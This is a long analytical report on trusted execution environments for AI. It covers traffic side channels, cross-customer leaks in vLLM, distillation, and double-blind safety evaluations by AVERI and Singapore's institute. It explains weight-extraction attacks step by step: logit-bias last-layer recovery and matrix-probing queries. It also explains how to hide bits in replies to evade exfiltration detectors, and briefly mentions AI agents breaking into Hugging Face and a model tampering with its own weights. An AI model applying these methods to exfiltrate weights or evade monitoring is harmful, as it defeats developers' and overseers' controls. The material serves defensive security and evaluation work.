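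Later research has inferred more from network traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Using only packet data, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It also placed the prompt in one of six categories, such as summarisation or code generation, with 76.7% accuracy.

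Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic of teams of AI agents. The classifier recognised which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, and it could still detect the task from one agent's traffic alone. Clinical reasoning was one of the ten, so an eavesdropper might learn that the hospital's agents were discussing a diagnosis rather than a contract. These numbers come from conditions that favoured the eavesdropper, since the classifier was given all the possible answers in advance. The models also ran on the researchers' own server, so the results don't show how well the commercial providers' fixes work.

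Other attacks exploit techniques that make models faster. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. Predictable text comes out in longer bursts, so the pattern of packets depends on the content. In research collected in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, attackers could identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Their accuracy was 78% to 100%, depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% for guessing. For one method, accuracy fell to 24% at a setting that makes the model's replies more varied. *NetEcho* (2025) tries to reconstruct whole conversations, though it has more difficulty with prompts than with replies.

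A TEE doesn't prevent any of this, because running a program in one doesn't change the sizes or timing of the packets it sends. The host can see the packets too, so a virtual private network, which Microsoft recommends to users, would hide them from the hospital's internet provider but not from the cloud company. Padding has to happen before encryption, which in the better design means inside the TEE, so it belongs in the code that the hospital's auditors read.

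The hospital's simplest precaution is to turn streaming off and wait for the whole summary, but the total length and the time taken still leak. McDonald and Bar Or cite research in which the number of tokens in a reply revealed the language of a translation or the category a model had chosen. If the hospital asked a model to answer "positive" or "no evidence of infection", the length of the reply could reveal the result. Padding every answer to the same length would prevent that.

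### Other users of the same model

A TEE usually encloses the whole serving program, which may serve hundreds of customers at once. The program processes their prompts in batches because this uses the GPU much more efficiently. Inside the TEE, only software keeps one customer's data separate from another's.

Software that handles user data can leak it through bugs. In 2023, a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. A TEE would not have prevented this leak, because the program itself sent the data to the wrong user.

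In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a leak of this kind. They attacked vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, through a known flaw that let an outsider run code in it. vLLM stores each conversation's key-value cache in blocks of GPU memory and looks up which blocks belong to each request. The researchers replaced this lookup with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, both got the reply "Hello, Alice!" The GPU ran its normal programs but received the wrong addresses.

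Their remedy, GIFT, takes the large serving program out of the trusted part of the system. vLLM has about 146,000 lines of code and 31 publicly listed security flaws, and PyTorch, which it builds on, has 2.4 million lines. But this software mostly decides where data should go and when, and it doesn't need to read them. GIFT therefore gives it only ciphertext. A record passes through the system as follows:

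1. The hospital's computer splits the record into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the hospital and a small program called the monitor can use.
2. The serving program schedules the request without being able to read it.
3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, puts them in GPU memory and notes which stretch of memory belongs to the hospital. If the serving program gives the wrong owner, the decryption fails.
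4. The monitor starts the GPU's calculation. It accepts only GPU programs registered in advance, and it has rules, worked out beforehand, for how each program moves data. By applying these rules it keeps track of who owns every result and can detect any attempt to mix two owners' data.
5. The monitor encrypts the summary with the hospital's key before the serving program gets it back.

The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, which makes it much easier to audit than vLLM. The basic version trusts the operating system and the hypervisor. A second version, GIFT-CC, runs the monitor in a TEE and so also protects against the cloud company. Shi and colleagues report that the two versions reduce the number of requests a server can handle by between 4% and 10.7%.

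Splitting the text on the hospital's computer also stops the tokenizer attack in the previous section, which relied on watching the server look up pieces of the prompt. With GIFT, the server no longer does these lookups. This is neater than randomly rearranging the tokenizer's tables, which *OTRO* dismisses because an attacker can locate the entries again by sending chosen queries.

GIFT does not cover side channels, and users of one model can spy on each other by timing responses. Some services share cached results between customers, so a prompt that begins the same way as another customer's gets a faster answer. An attacker can send guesses and see which ones get fast answers. A separate cache for each customer would stop this, but the service would have to repeat some work. A hospital with enough traffic could also pay for its own TEE, which would keep other customers out.

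### Confidentiality and other kinds of privacy

A TEE controls who can observe a computation. People often expect more than that from a service that calls itself private.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model inside a TEE by training it further on patient records. Nobody sees the records during training. But language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so an authorised user may later type the beginning of a patient's letter and get the rest back. The TEE has worked correctly, because it is supposed to deliver the model's output to the user.

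Differential privacy addresses this danger. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can influence a result. Let D and D′ be two sets of training records that differ only in one patient's data, and let M be a training procedure that includes some random noise. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

```
P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]
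```

Suppose ε is 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105. If a model trained without Mrs Smith's record would mention a heart condition in answer to some question 1% of the time, a model trained with her record would do so at most about 1.1% of the time, so an outsider can learn very little about her from the answer. The limit applies to everything that anyone later does with the model, including asking questions that nobody thought of during training. Achieving it requires adding noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, and methods for large models generally provide a weaker limit than this.

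Differential privacy and TEEs protect against different people. The ordinary form of differential privacy protects Mrs Smith from people who use the trained model, but whoever runs the training still sees her full record. A TEE hides her record from whoever runs the training, but it doesn't limit what users can later learn from the model. A hospital worried about both groups needs both techniques. But differential privacy is little use for the original task of summarising a record, because a summary that barely depended on the patient would be worthless.

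The guarantees also leave open how long data is kept and whether it is used lawfully. Attestation can support a promise to delete prompts if someone has checked that the approved program stores nothing. But the host can keep the encrypted traffic indefinitely, so deletion in practice means destroying every key that could decrypt it.

A TEE also cannot establish that the hospital had the right to send the record, or that a doctor may use the summary for a new purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that confidential inference may allow customers to use AI on health data. It removes one important objection to that use, but the hospital will still face other legal objections.

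### What ordinary queries reveal about the weights

The developer faces a similar limit. A TEE hides the weights, but customers receive answers that depend on them. Someone who collects enough answers can learn something about the weights without attacking the server.

The most productive method is distillation, which means sending a large number of prompts to a strong model and training a weaker model on the replies. The weaker model doesn't contain the original weights, but it may acquire many of the abilities that made them worth stealing. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

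In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts were mainly about coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and it has a commercial and political interest in them.

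Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new defences cut harvested data by around 90% to 99%. The defences focus on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which imitators value most. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how this reasoning moves between accounts, blocks suspicious requests with a two-stage classifier, and bans, limits or charges persistent offenders. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, according to company figures in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Imitators can presumably still train on the final answers, and the reported drop covers only the harvesting that Anthropic can detect.

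All these defences depend on inspecting customers' prompts. A provider that cannot read those prompts would have to run the classifier inside the TEE, so protecting the hospital's records makes it harder to protect the weights from imitation.

Queries have also revealed actual weights, though only a small part of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The last layer is a matrix W that turns the model's internal result, a list of h numbers, into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

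```
scores = W · g(prompt)
```

Here g is the rest of the model. Since h is much smaller than l, the scores cannot vary freely. For example, the largest original LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but an h of 8,192, so its 32,000 scores can vary in at most 8,192 independent directions.

An attacker sends more than h random prompts and puts the resulting lists of scores side by side in a matrix Q. Q has h independent columns, so counting them reveals the model's width. The singular value decomposition of Q then gives W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker recovers the weight matrix W up to a change of coordinates. On an open model with an h of 2,048, the number of significant singular values stopped growing after 2,048 prompts, as the mathematics predicts.

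OpenAI's service did not show the full list of scores. It gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. That was enough. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five next to the token R that was already the likeliest. If y is a reported log-probability and z a true score, then for each of the four tokens

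```
z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B
```

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary, four tokens at a time, gives every score relative to R. OpenAI confirmed the widths found for ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048). Carlini and colleagues also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

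The attack is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. Blocking requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities raises the cost about tenfold, and removing the logit bias defeats every version that Carlini and colleagues devised. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the calculations between layers are not linear. In the LLaMA model, the last layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

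The attack would have worked just as well against a model in a TEE, since it used only features the service offered to every customer. A developer who relies on a TEE should therefore make the approved program return only text, unless customers have a good reason to need more.

### Which threats a TEE stops

The table assumes that the hardware works and that the client checks attestation.

| Threat | Does a TEE stop it? | What else is needed |
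|---|---|---|
| The host or an administrator reads prompts or weights in memory | Yes | Nothing further |
| A front-end server reads the prompts | No | Encryption that ends inside the TEE |
| The approved program logs or stores prompts | No | An audit of the source code and a reproducible build |
| An outside tool receives part of a prompt | No | Attested tools, or a short list of permitted destinations |
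| Account, billing or network data identify the user | No | Shared accounts, a relay, less record-keeping |
| The size and timing of replies reveal the topic | No | Padding, larger chunks, or no streaming |
| One customer's data reach another customer | Only if each has a separate TEE | Per-user keys, tracking of data in the GPU, separate caches |
| The model repeats its training data | No | Careful selection of training data, differential privacy |
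| The provider keeps data too long or uses them unlawfully | Partly, if the approved code prevents it | Destruction of keys, contracts, legal oversight |
| Someone copies weights from a backup or a training server | No | Encryption or destruction of every other copy |
| A competitor trains a model on the answers | No | Detection, limits on accounts, hidden reasoning |
| Queries recover part of the weights | No | An interface that returns only text |

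## Testing a secret model with secret questions

Like the hospital, an outside evaluator testing a proprietary AI model has to send text to a model that someone else owns, and doesn't want the owner to read it. The evaluator needs to keep its test questions secret because training on them can inflate the model's score.

### The questions or the weights

An evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary online service gives the developer every question unencrypted. This can spoil the test even if the developer doesn't cheat, because logged questions can end up in training data, from which the next model learns the answers. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say a 2024 study found strong evidence of it in about half of 31 models. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the study's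 abstract mentions "substantial instances" but no such fraction. Trask and colleagues also cite newer work in which contamination inflated scores, more so for larger models.

The developer can promise by contract to keep no logs. Such promises have long kept test questions confidential, but the evaluator has to trust the developer, which could still expose the questions by accident.

The other option is for the evaluator to run the model. This is easy with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but the developer of a proprietary model would have to hand over the weights, its most valuable asset. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received unencrypted frontier weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

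The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined the developer's side of the problem with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts and describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need. It lists seven risks of giving evaluators access: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety measures), accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the evaluation.

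A TEE helps most with theft. It also reduces accidental exposure, because no copy of the weights reaches the evaluator's computers, and it reduces lingering access, because access ends when the TEE shuts down. It does little about jailbreaks or imitation of the model, since both can work through the model's ordinary answers.

### How both sides keep their secrets

A TEE on its own protects a customer from the cloud company. A double-blind evaluation has two customers, and each also wants protection from the other. Trask and colleagues illustrate a solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. One millionaire starts a TEE with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and stops. Both check the attestation report before sending their numbers, so neither has to trust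 the other.

Now suppose a government institute has 500 secret questions about dangerous pathogens and wants to put them to a company's model. OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops an open-source library called PySyft that manages this kind of exchange:

1. The company publishes a mock model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, and the institute publishes mock questions in the same format as the real ones. Each side can then write and try out its code without seeing the other's secret. If the model has a standard interface, they can skip this step.
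2. The company submits the code that runs the model, and the institute submits the code that asks the questions and processes the answers. They also state what may go in, what may come out and who may receive it.
3. Each side reads the code and approves it. PySyft runs nothing until both have agreed.
4. Each side checks the TEE's attestation report, in the way that a key broker does before it releases a key.
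5. The company sends the weights and the institute sends the questions, each over its own encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
6. The TEE runs the approved code.
7. It releases the results to the agreed recipients, which may be only one of the parties.
8. The TEE shuts down and removes whatever data remain.

The order of these steps can vary. In the 2026 version, the parties check attestation before they upload any code, and approve the code afterwards. One party also has to rent the machine, which lets it switch the TEE off but gives it no other privilege.

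The third step is difficult because the code may itself be secret. The company's code reveals the model's architecture, and the institute's may reveal how it grades. Trask and colleagues observe that even secret code consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding or multiplying matrices. The company can therefore black out the sensitive passages, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that they call only operations on an agreed list. None of these operations can open a network connection or write data where it might leave the TEE. The institute can then approve a passage it hasn't read, because the passage has no direct way to send the questions out. The institute can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

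The results leave the TEE, so both sides still have to consider what they could leak. If the company receives only the number of harmful answers out of 500, the result has 501 possible values and can carry about nine bits of information, far too little to reveal the questions. If it receives the full answers, code hidden in its software could copy the questions into them. The institute could similarly disguise pieces of the weights as answers. But weights are much harder to steal this way than questions, because 500 answers of 300 tokens each hold a few hundred kilobytes at most, while the weights of even a small language model take up gigabytes.

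### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of the H100's confidential mode for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

Both sides used stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, instead of its own models, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, instead of its confidential tests. Each organisation set up its own PySyft server, called a Datasite, to hold its asset and a mock version of it. The computation ran on a third system, a confidential container on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an H100 GPU. Someone had to change the firewall rules before the three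 could communicate, and both parties had to approve the connections.

A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock assets and submitted it. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code, and both could consult a shared log of every action in the project. Microsoft and NVIDIA services verified the attestation. The two assets then went to the TEE over encrypted channels, the evaluation ran, and only the researcher who had started it received the results.

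The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the remaining time, almost 27 minutes, writing and approving the computation. This was probably a best case, because everyone involved was on the same call. Trask and colleagues consider the time people spent the main finding, and attribute the 71 seconds to immature software that better engineering could speed up.

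The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but not whether either would trust it with a valuable secret. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this central milestone had not yet been reached. Five rows are also too few to reveal much about a model's knowledge of biology.

The outside researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture. This did no harm because GPT-2 is public, but a company would want to hide the architecture of its best model. OpenMined was working on a way for the evaluator to propose operations on the model without seeing its internal layout. The participants also found the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something closer to the lock icon in a web browser.

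### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google's model weights and the evaluators' prompts were both real secrets. Two organisations evaluated the model separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that opened in January 2026, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

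AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, along with cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had obtained them under strict non-disclosure terms and hadn't shared them widely even within its working groups. Such prompts are worth protecting because each one loses much of its value once a developer has seen it.

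The model ran on a single Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and one H100. Google's weights streamed into the TEE, where Google's serving software ran the model and PySyft managed the approvals. The serving software received requests through a channel between programs on the same machine. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand and decrypted the outputs afterwards, and its staff judged the answers.

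Nobody has published a score for the model. *Double Blind Evals* contains neither results nor the number of prompts. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. The public therefore has evidence from the pilot about the procedure, but none about how safe Gemini is. The technical report also states that the TEE adds less than 5% computing overhead, but this figure comes from NVIDIA and the pilot didn't measure it.

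Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, claim on Google DeepMind's behalf that the pilot was the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. OpenMined makes the same claim, and the technical report states it more cautiously, as a belief. All of these claims come from participants in the pilot. MLCommons had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google Cloud environment, so the claim to be first depends on the kind of model. "Frontier class" is also a generous description. Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, and it had been on general release for more than a year by the time of the announcement. Still, its weights were secret, unlike GPT-2's.

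### How much AVERI still had to trust Google

Google owned the model, so it was not supposed to see the prompts. It was also the service provider and supplied much of the software inside the TEE.

| Part of the system | Supplier | What AVERI could check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its TEE | Intel | A signed report, but not the source of the lowest-level firmware |
| GPU | NVIDIA | A signed report |
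| Operating system in the TEE | Google | Open source code and published measurements, but no independent rebuild |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Open source code |
| Software that runs Gemini | Google | Only part of the code |
| Verification of the attestation report | Google | Nothing without relying on Google's service |

The most serious gap is in the software that runs Gemini. The plan was to build the model entirely from operations in open-source libraries, so that the list of permitted operations could cover everything Google had blacked out. Trask and colleagues report that this required too much engineering for the project. The model still used some of Google's proprietary operations, and nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

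The operating system is a smaller problem. Its source is open, and an outside party has validated the build process, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because each one requires a private signing key. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied partly on Google for evidence that the TEE was sound, even though the TEE was supposed to guard against Google.

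Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts," but this claim is stronger than the technical report supports. AVERI had good reason to believe that Google's staff couldn't read the prompts while running the service normally, but it couldn't verify that Google's code wouldn't leak them.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company could defeat such a system only by colluding with the chip maker, and that it could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. TEE.fail contradicts this, since Chuang and colleagues used only cheap equipment and the kind of access a cloud company has to its own servers, without help from Intel.

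How much this matters depends on what the evaluator fears. Google seems very unlikely to attach a circuit board to its own server to steal a few safety questions. It is much more likely that the questions would accidentally end up in a log and then in a training set, and the pilot's design makes even that very unlikely. An intelligence agency whose questions reveal what it knows about cyberattacks would have more to lose and face more determined opponents. It should insist on an independent verifier and a machine that the model owner doesn't control.

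### What an attested result proves

The pilots used attestation to decide whether to send secrets into a TEE. The same mechanism can also support the result that comes out. The TEE could sign a statement of this kind:

```
Sign(m, H(weights), H(questions), H(answers), score)
```

As before, m is the measurement and H the hash function. A regulator who checks the signature learns that this software, given these weights and these questions, produced this score. Neither secret is in the statement. If the institute retires its questions a few years later and publishes them, anyone can hash them and confirm that the test used those questions and no easier ones. (For a short list of guessable questions, the institute would first have to mix in a random number, or an outsider could test guesses against the hash.)

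Without attestation, the regulator has to trust whoever reports the score. A company could misreport it or secretly run a different model. The signature makes both much harder, as long as the hardware hasn't been compromised and someone has audited the software.

The attestation statement covers only what happened inside the TEE. In AVERI's pilot, people graded the answers outside the TEE, so attestation could have covered the answers but not the grades. Grading inside the TEE would require a program, which may be worse than a person at judging borderline answers about self-harm.

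A signature also doesn't make the test a good one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to larger systems and groups of agents. If 500 questions about pathogens fail to measure whether a model could help someone make one, running them in a TEE will produce a score that is authentic but has little value.

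The tested model may also differ from the one customers use. The company could submit a cautious version for testing and sell another, or update the model the following week. A customer could detect this only if the company also served the model from a TEE and included a hash of the weights in the attestation, as Tinfoil does. The customer could then compare that hash with the one from the test, but a match would cover only the weights and not the rest of the product. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which adds an interface, data sources and safety filters, and the same model can pose very different risks in different systems. A test of the model alone would miss a filter that blocks most of its harmful answers, or a tool that lets it act on them.

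A company can also mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. According to research that Trask and colleagues cite, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4, and then published the best-scoring one. Each of the 27 results could have come with a valid attestation report. To expose the selection, the evaluator would have to log every run and publish how many there were.

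Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain a very capable model during a test. If the model tampered with its own weights or the software around it, they suggest, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This is doubtful, because a measurement records software as it loads. Their paper describes an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the TEE has issued its signed hash. A model that altered a program in memory could also go unnoticed, unless the designers added a check that runs continuously.

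### Who is likely to use it

Demand for outside evaluation is growing. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary commitment to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance, according to MINT Research. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, which endorsed the Illinois bill, complains that such rules call for security and privacy in audits but include little detail on how to achieve them.

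In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, announced a research agreement with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The two will use PySyft to develop ways of evaluating AI when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial or national security reasons. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't oblige any AI company to submit a model, but an official standard might spare each pair of organisations from negotiating its own procedure.

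Such a standard would address the main obstacle in both pilots. In 2026, as in 2024, the legal agreements and code review were more of a burden than the computing. A company with ten evaluators would have to go through the process ten times, and again whenever its serving software changed. Trask and colleagues describe a long-term goal of a standard check that needs almost no human effort.

Money may affect the results more than any hardware flaw. NPR reports that outside evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and have far less power than the companies whose models they test. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini pilot and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. *Double Blind Evals* has thirty authors, half of whom list Google as an affiliation. A TEE can hide an evaluator's questions from a company, but the company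 may still decide which evaluators to invite and whether to publish what they find. Brookings makes a related point in the title of its 2026 piece, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*.

Many evaluations don't need a TEE. When three researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They had no secret test to protect, so working on the company's terms didn't weaken the inquiry. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, wants outsiders to examine models partway through training. It proposes to protect the developer by using the developer's own machines and limiting how much data can leave them. Double-blind evaluation is most useful when the questions are dangerous, classified or expensive to replace.

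The largest models can't yet be tested this way. Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step. The 2024 team had already warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of the model to anyone watching the network.

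## Research and training on weights that nobody can copy

In both evaluation pilots, prompts went into a TEE and answers came out. Many safety researchers need to see or change what happens inside the model. In interpretability research, they study a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt, to work out how it reaches its answer. Researchers also switch off part of a model to see what changes, which is called ablation, and change its weights through fine-tuning.

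*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists tests that outside evaluators could run with such access. They could look for a backdoor, a planted phrase that makes the model misbehave, by examining gradients, which measure how much a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. They could erase a concept from the activations to test whether the model relied on it. They could also fine-tune the model and check whether it is still safe. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions will miss any dangerous behaviour that those questions don't trigger.

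### Why experiments are harder to confine than tests

A test program can stay the same for months, but a researcher may write new code several times a day. Every new version changes the measurement, so someone has to approve it before the key broker releases the weights.

Attestation takes much less time than the human work of writing and approving a computation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that attests each program separately inside a confidential virtual machine. Attesting the machine and its GPU took 1.16 seconds, and attesting a minimal program added about 15 milliseconds. In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, people spent almost 27 minutes writing and approving one computation. At that rate, ten experiments a day would take about four and a half hours.

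Researchers also need to debug programs that fail, and a TEE disables the tools they use to do it. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler could not trace the GPU's work in confidential mode, and that a standard timer sometimes returned negative durations. To time individual commands, they had to turn on debug mode, and a key broker should never accept debug mode for secret weights. Researchers can develop the code on a public model first, but some bugs appear only with the secret one.

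Many researchers also expect to log in to the machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data. Their system therefore gives keys only to the attested application and disables memory dumps. A researcher's session would need similar restrictions, which would make it much less useful.

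The hardest problem is deciding what to output. An evaluator may need only a score, but a researcher may want activations, gradients or a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose the developer's model has 70 billion weights (parameters), stored at two bytes each:

```
70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 GB
```

An output limit caps how much data may leave. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. The limit therefore works even against malicious code that a reviewer has missed.

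The table compares two limits. It assumes that the model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte numbers per token.

| Output | Size | Time at 10 GB a day | Time at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 GB | 14 days | 38 years |
| One gradient for every weight | 140 GB | 14 days | 38 years |
| All the weights, compressed to 2 bits each | 17.5 GB | 42 hours | Nearly 5 years |
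| Activations of every layer for a 1,000-token prompt | 1.3 GB | 3 hours | 131 days |
| A LoRA adapter with 20 million weights | 40 MB | 6 minutes | 4 days |
| A table of results | 10 KB | Under a second | Under 2 minutes |

The higher limit is a poor compromise. It lets a researcher take out full activations for only seven prompts a day, but a thief could steal the whole model in two weeks by disguising weights as activations. With the lower limit, researchers have to analyse the activations inside the TEE and take out only graphs and tables. This seems better, since most experiments end in a graph or a table anyway.

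Compression makes theft faster, as the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests, so the developer should base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful. The limit must also apply to everyone's combined output, because twenty colluding researchers who each took out 10 MB a day could remove the compressed model in about three months.

A commercial service cannot set its limit so low because it has to send answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting the rate and format of outputs and requiring every message that leaves the server to answer a request. It also reports that Anthropic limits output from its systems.

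The service can also check whether its replies are ones the model would have produced. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a check of this kind on four models. Some attackers who knew the random seed behind the replies, and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, escaped detection for 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the 70-billion-weight model would take about 37 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. The check is less useful for experiments, because if the approved code contains a leak, running it again produces the same leak.

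### Reviewing code and restricting queries

A code reviewer can reject a program that plainly writes weights to its output, but could more easily miss one that hides them in the last digits of its activations, where they would look like rounding errors. Code review and an output limit therefore work best together, because the limit restricts how much of the weights a program can leak if reviewers miss it.

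A fixed query interface reduces the amount of code to review. The researcher chooses from a list of operations, such as reading or replacing the activations of one layer, and the developer's program carries them out. The program and its measurement stay the same across experiments, so the developer can audit the program once.

*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a flexible way to experiment on a model remotely. The researcher's code produces a graph of the desired changes to the model, and a server applies them, so the researcher never has to store the weights. The service is for open-weight models, so it tests whether the method is convenient but not whether it can keep a model secret.

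Even a short list of operations can reveal weights. Suppose one step of the model multiplies a list of numbers x by a secret matrix W, and the interface lets researchers set x and read the result:

```
y = W · x
```

If a researcher sets the first number in x to 1 and all the others to 0, y is the first column of W. Repeating this for each position in x gives all of W. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, this takes 8,192 queries and produces 134 MB of output, which would take 13 days at 10 MB a day. The interface could make this much slower by returning only a rounded measure of how the change to x affected the model's answer.

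### Access for outside researchers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
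|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as activations or token probabilities | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals, including gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when a release depends on the result |

Outside evaluators usually get only brief access, at something close to AL1. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access would help evaluators find dangerous capabilities that they now miss, but would also make the model easier to steal or tamper with. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks, but consider secure enclaves still too burdensome to use reliably at scale.

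An evaluator at AL3 doesn't have to receive the weights. Tlaie and Farrell use "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any process on a model without being able to copy it. A TEE with a strict output limit is a natural way to provide this access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unanswered question whether TEEs could support such research while addressing companies' commercial and safety concerns.

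A simpler method is for the model's owner to run the researcher's code. *Structured access* (2022) suggested that a researcher could upload an interpretability tool, and the developer would run it and send back the results. It left open whether researchers could study individual neurons without learning too much about how to recreate the model.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of this approach at the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers used PySyft's process of mock data, review and approval to study the platform's recommendation algorithm, and found that it did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The trial used records of what the algorithm had recommended, which are much easier to share safely than a language model's activations.

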